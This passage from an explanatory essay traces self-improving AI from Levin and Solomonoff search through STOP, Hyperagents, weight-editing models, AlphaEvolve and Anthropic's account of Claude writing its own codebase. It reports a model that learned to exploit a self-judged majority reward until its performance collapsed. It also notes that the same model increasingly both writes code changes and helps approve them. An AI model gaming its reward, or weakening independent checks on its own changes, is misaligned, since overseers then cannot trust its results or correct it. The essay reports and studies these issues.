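Universal search finds a program sooner if it gives that program a higher probability. A trained language model can be seen as a learned prior over programs that assigns high probabilities to the kinds of programs people write. The 20-instruction proof technique in the earlier example had a probability of about 10⁻³⁴. If a model gave each correct instruction a probability of 1/2, the technique's probability would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

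Solomonoff wanted to learn such probabilities from solved problems, but systems built on language models mostly just resemble his idea. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) cites Levin's search as a contrast, because it goes through programs without regard to the goal, whereas a prompt can describe the goal to a language model. Georgiev and colleagues come closer to Solomonoff when they suggest that searching among programs favors simple, regular mathematical objects, because these have short programs.

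The learned prior lacks universal search's guarantee. Levin's method gives every program some share of the time, but a language model may give the right program such a low probability that the search never tries it. The model also doesn't learn permanently from an AlphaEvolve search. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, this kind of search does not train the model on the problem. Earlier results can influence its suggestions only through the prompt. Solomonoff's system would have kept its updated probabilities for the next problem. Novikov and colleagues suggest doing something similar by training the next language model on what AlphaEvolve has found.

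### Improving the improver

Zelikman and colleagues built a system, the Self-Taught Optimizer, that revises its own procedure for improving programs. They cite Good, the Gödel machine and Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. Their "improver" is a short program that asks a language model for several better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, it can work on itself:

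new *I* = *I*(score, *I*, *L*)

Here *I* is the improver, *L* is the language model, and the score is an improver's average performance on a set of ordinary tasks.

The main task was to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples. Each label indicated whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions was odd, but some of the examples were mislabeled. The average score on new examples rose as the improver revised itself using GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, but fell with two weaker models.

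An improver that had revised itself four times with GPT-4 also did better than the original on five other tasks. Scores rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on a logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on a problem about placing facilities.

GPT-4 sometimes proposed genetic algorithms, many of which changed characters or lines at random, similar to Friedberg's experiment. The more sensible versions used the language model to make the mutations. GPT-3.5, one of the weaker models, proposed replacing random pieces of text, which did little harm to short solutions but damaged the improver's own, longer code.

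The Self-Taught Optimizer meets Han and colleagues' standard for recursive self-improvement because the revised improver makes the next revision. But Zelikman and colleagues say it is not full recursive self-improvement, since the underlying model, GPT-4, never changes.

### An editable improvement procedure

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond programming. The earlier system has a fixed, handwritten step that turns an agent's results into instructions for what to improve. This works for coding because an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing its own code, which would not be true of an agent that got better at writing poetry. *Hyperagents* therefore combines two parts in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself.

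They tested this on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on designing rewards that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on unseen tasks over five runs:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive of earlier versions | 0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to the tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
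| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The gain in paper review looks larger than it was because the initial agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning to format them. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was small enough to be due to chance, but they did about as well without anyone adapting them to the tasks.

When Lenat's heuristic H13 improved itself, Eurisko tested the result on the same job that had produced it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave their hyperagents a harder test. They took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, stopped them from changing further, and had them improve agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the median gain was 0.62, compared with zero for the initial meta agent.

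This is good evidence that the procedure for making improvements had itself improved. Among other changes, the meta agents had added score tracking across versions and a memory for lessons learned. According to one note, an earlier change had overcorrected and the agent was now accepting 94 percent of papers. Eurisko had similarly written itself a rule against repeating a mistake, but this is only a resemblance. *Hyperagents* cites Good and Schmidhuber but not Lenat or Yudkowsky.

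The advantage did not keep growing. In 200-round runs, where the meta agents could again change, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, not a significant difference. Both groups began at zero, and for those starting from scratch the reason was again the format of their answers. When the system started instead with a good human-designed grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

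### Models that change their own weights

All these systems leave the language model as it is and change the code around it, often called the scaffold. According to *SIA* (2026), such changes mostly fix things like parsing and retries, and rarely produce reasoning that the model could not have produced with the right prompt. *SIA* describes a system that changes both the scaffold and the model's weights.

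In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write the material for its own further training. Given a passage, for example, the model writes out some of the passage's implications, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the model's weights to fit them. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write useful material by rewarding it when the material improves its later answers. The model therefore changes its weights only indirectly, and the training algorithm stays fixed. In Schmidhuber's 1993 design and the modern self-referential matrix, the network's outputs set the weight changes directly.

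When a model also judges its own answers, its training can reward wrong ones. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which a model received a reward whenever its answer agreed with the majority of its own attempts. Performance improved at first, but with prolonged training the model learned to exploit the reward and performance suddenly collapsed. Samuel had guarded against a similar danger in his checkers program by including a piece-advantage term that the program could not alter.

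*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) comes closest to the 1993 idea. An open model with 27 billion weights had access to those weights and its graded answers, and could run itself. It identified where it was failing and edited the weights responsible, without gradient descent, which raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 points. It tested its edits on practice problems before submitting them, and over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rose. Smaller models in one family either made no edits or damaged themselves.

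| Design | What may change | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program, and some of the prompts | Language models | Higher scores make a program more likely to be a parent | Language models, scoring function, unmarked code |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver | The improver, using a language model | The improver's own choice, usually the highest score | Language model, tasks, scoring |
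| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | The meta agent | More offspring for higher scores | Language model, tasks, scoring, choice of parents |
| Self-adapting language models | The model's weights | Training material the model writes | Reward for better answers after training | Training algorithm, reward |
| Model that rewrites its weights | The model's weights | The model | Tests on practice problems | The problems and their grading |

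### From source code to weights

Most early designers imagined a program whose intelligence was in code that it could read. A language model's abilities are mainly in its weights, which neither people nor the model can read like source code. Reading 27 billion numbers at one per second would take more than 850 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what each one does. The model that rewrote its own weights could locate and repair particular faults, which is much less than understanding how the weights as a whole produce its intelligence. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on the introspection threshold, count this incomplete access among the likely obstacles to sustained self-improvement.

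Many systems keep the model in their fixed core partly because the scaffold is ordinary code, which a language model can read, change and restore if a change is bad. Gao and colleagues also see an advantage in improving an agent without retraining its model.

Larger improvements usually come from training a new model, and the current model can help with that. AlphaEvolve uses the Gemini family of language models, and it found a better rule for dividing up large multiplications in the software that trains them, a task similar to choosing the cutoff in the sorting example. The new rule made that part of the software 23 percent faster on average but shortened training by only 1 percent, which implies that this part took up roughly a twentieth of the training time. The benefit went to later versions of Gemini, and Novikov and colleagues say this feedback loop takes months, whereas a seed AI or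 a Gödel machine would have started using its improvement at once.

Designers have also mostly abandoned the requirement of proof and the hope of starting with almost nothing. Turing wanted a child program with little built into it, and Tierra began with a program that could only copy itself. The newer systems start with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would give Eurisko a similar advantage.

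### Compared with Good and Yudkowsky

Good expected machines to design their successors, which is closer to training new models than to a program rewriting itself. He also correctly expected a very large neural network that would learn partly from reward. But he thought the machine would far surpass people before it took over the design work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a more gradual change. By May, the company's model Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

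Claude was also much better than people at some well-defined experiments. In one test, it has to speed up the code that trains a small model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The company warns against expecting the same speedup in real training.

In another project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Anthropic says full recursive self-improvement has not yet been reached, and it considers choosing goals to be the main remaining gap between Claude and a system that could design its own successor.

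Yudkowsky was right that someone would have to build most of the intelligence before self-improvement could begin. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training software also fits the early stages he described, in which the AI improves small, measurable parts of itself. He expected self-understanding to drive the later stages, but Claude helps build its successors even though it cannot read its own weights as code.

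Good's paper did not explain how to check a new design before switching to it. At Anthropic, people reviewed the code, and their reviews became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, now reads every proposed change first. A test on past changes showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. Lenat and Samuel kept part of the checking where their programs could not alter it, but at Anthropic the same model increasingly both writes the changes and helps decide which ones to accept.
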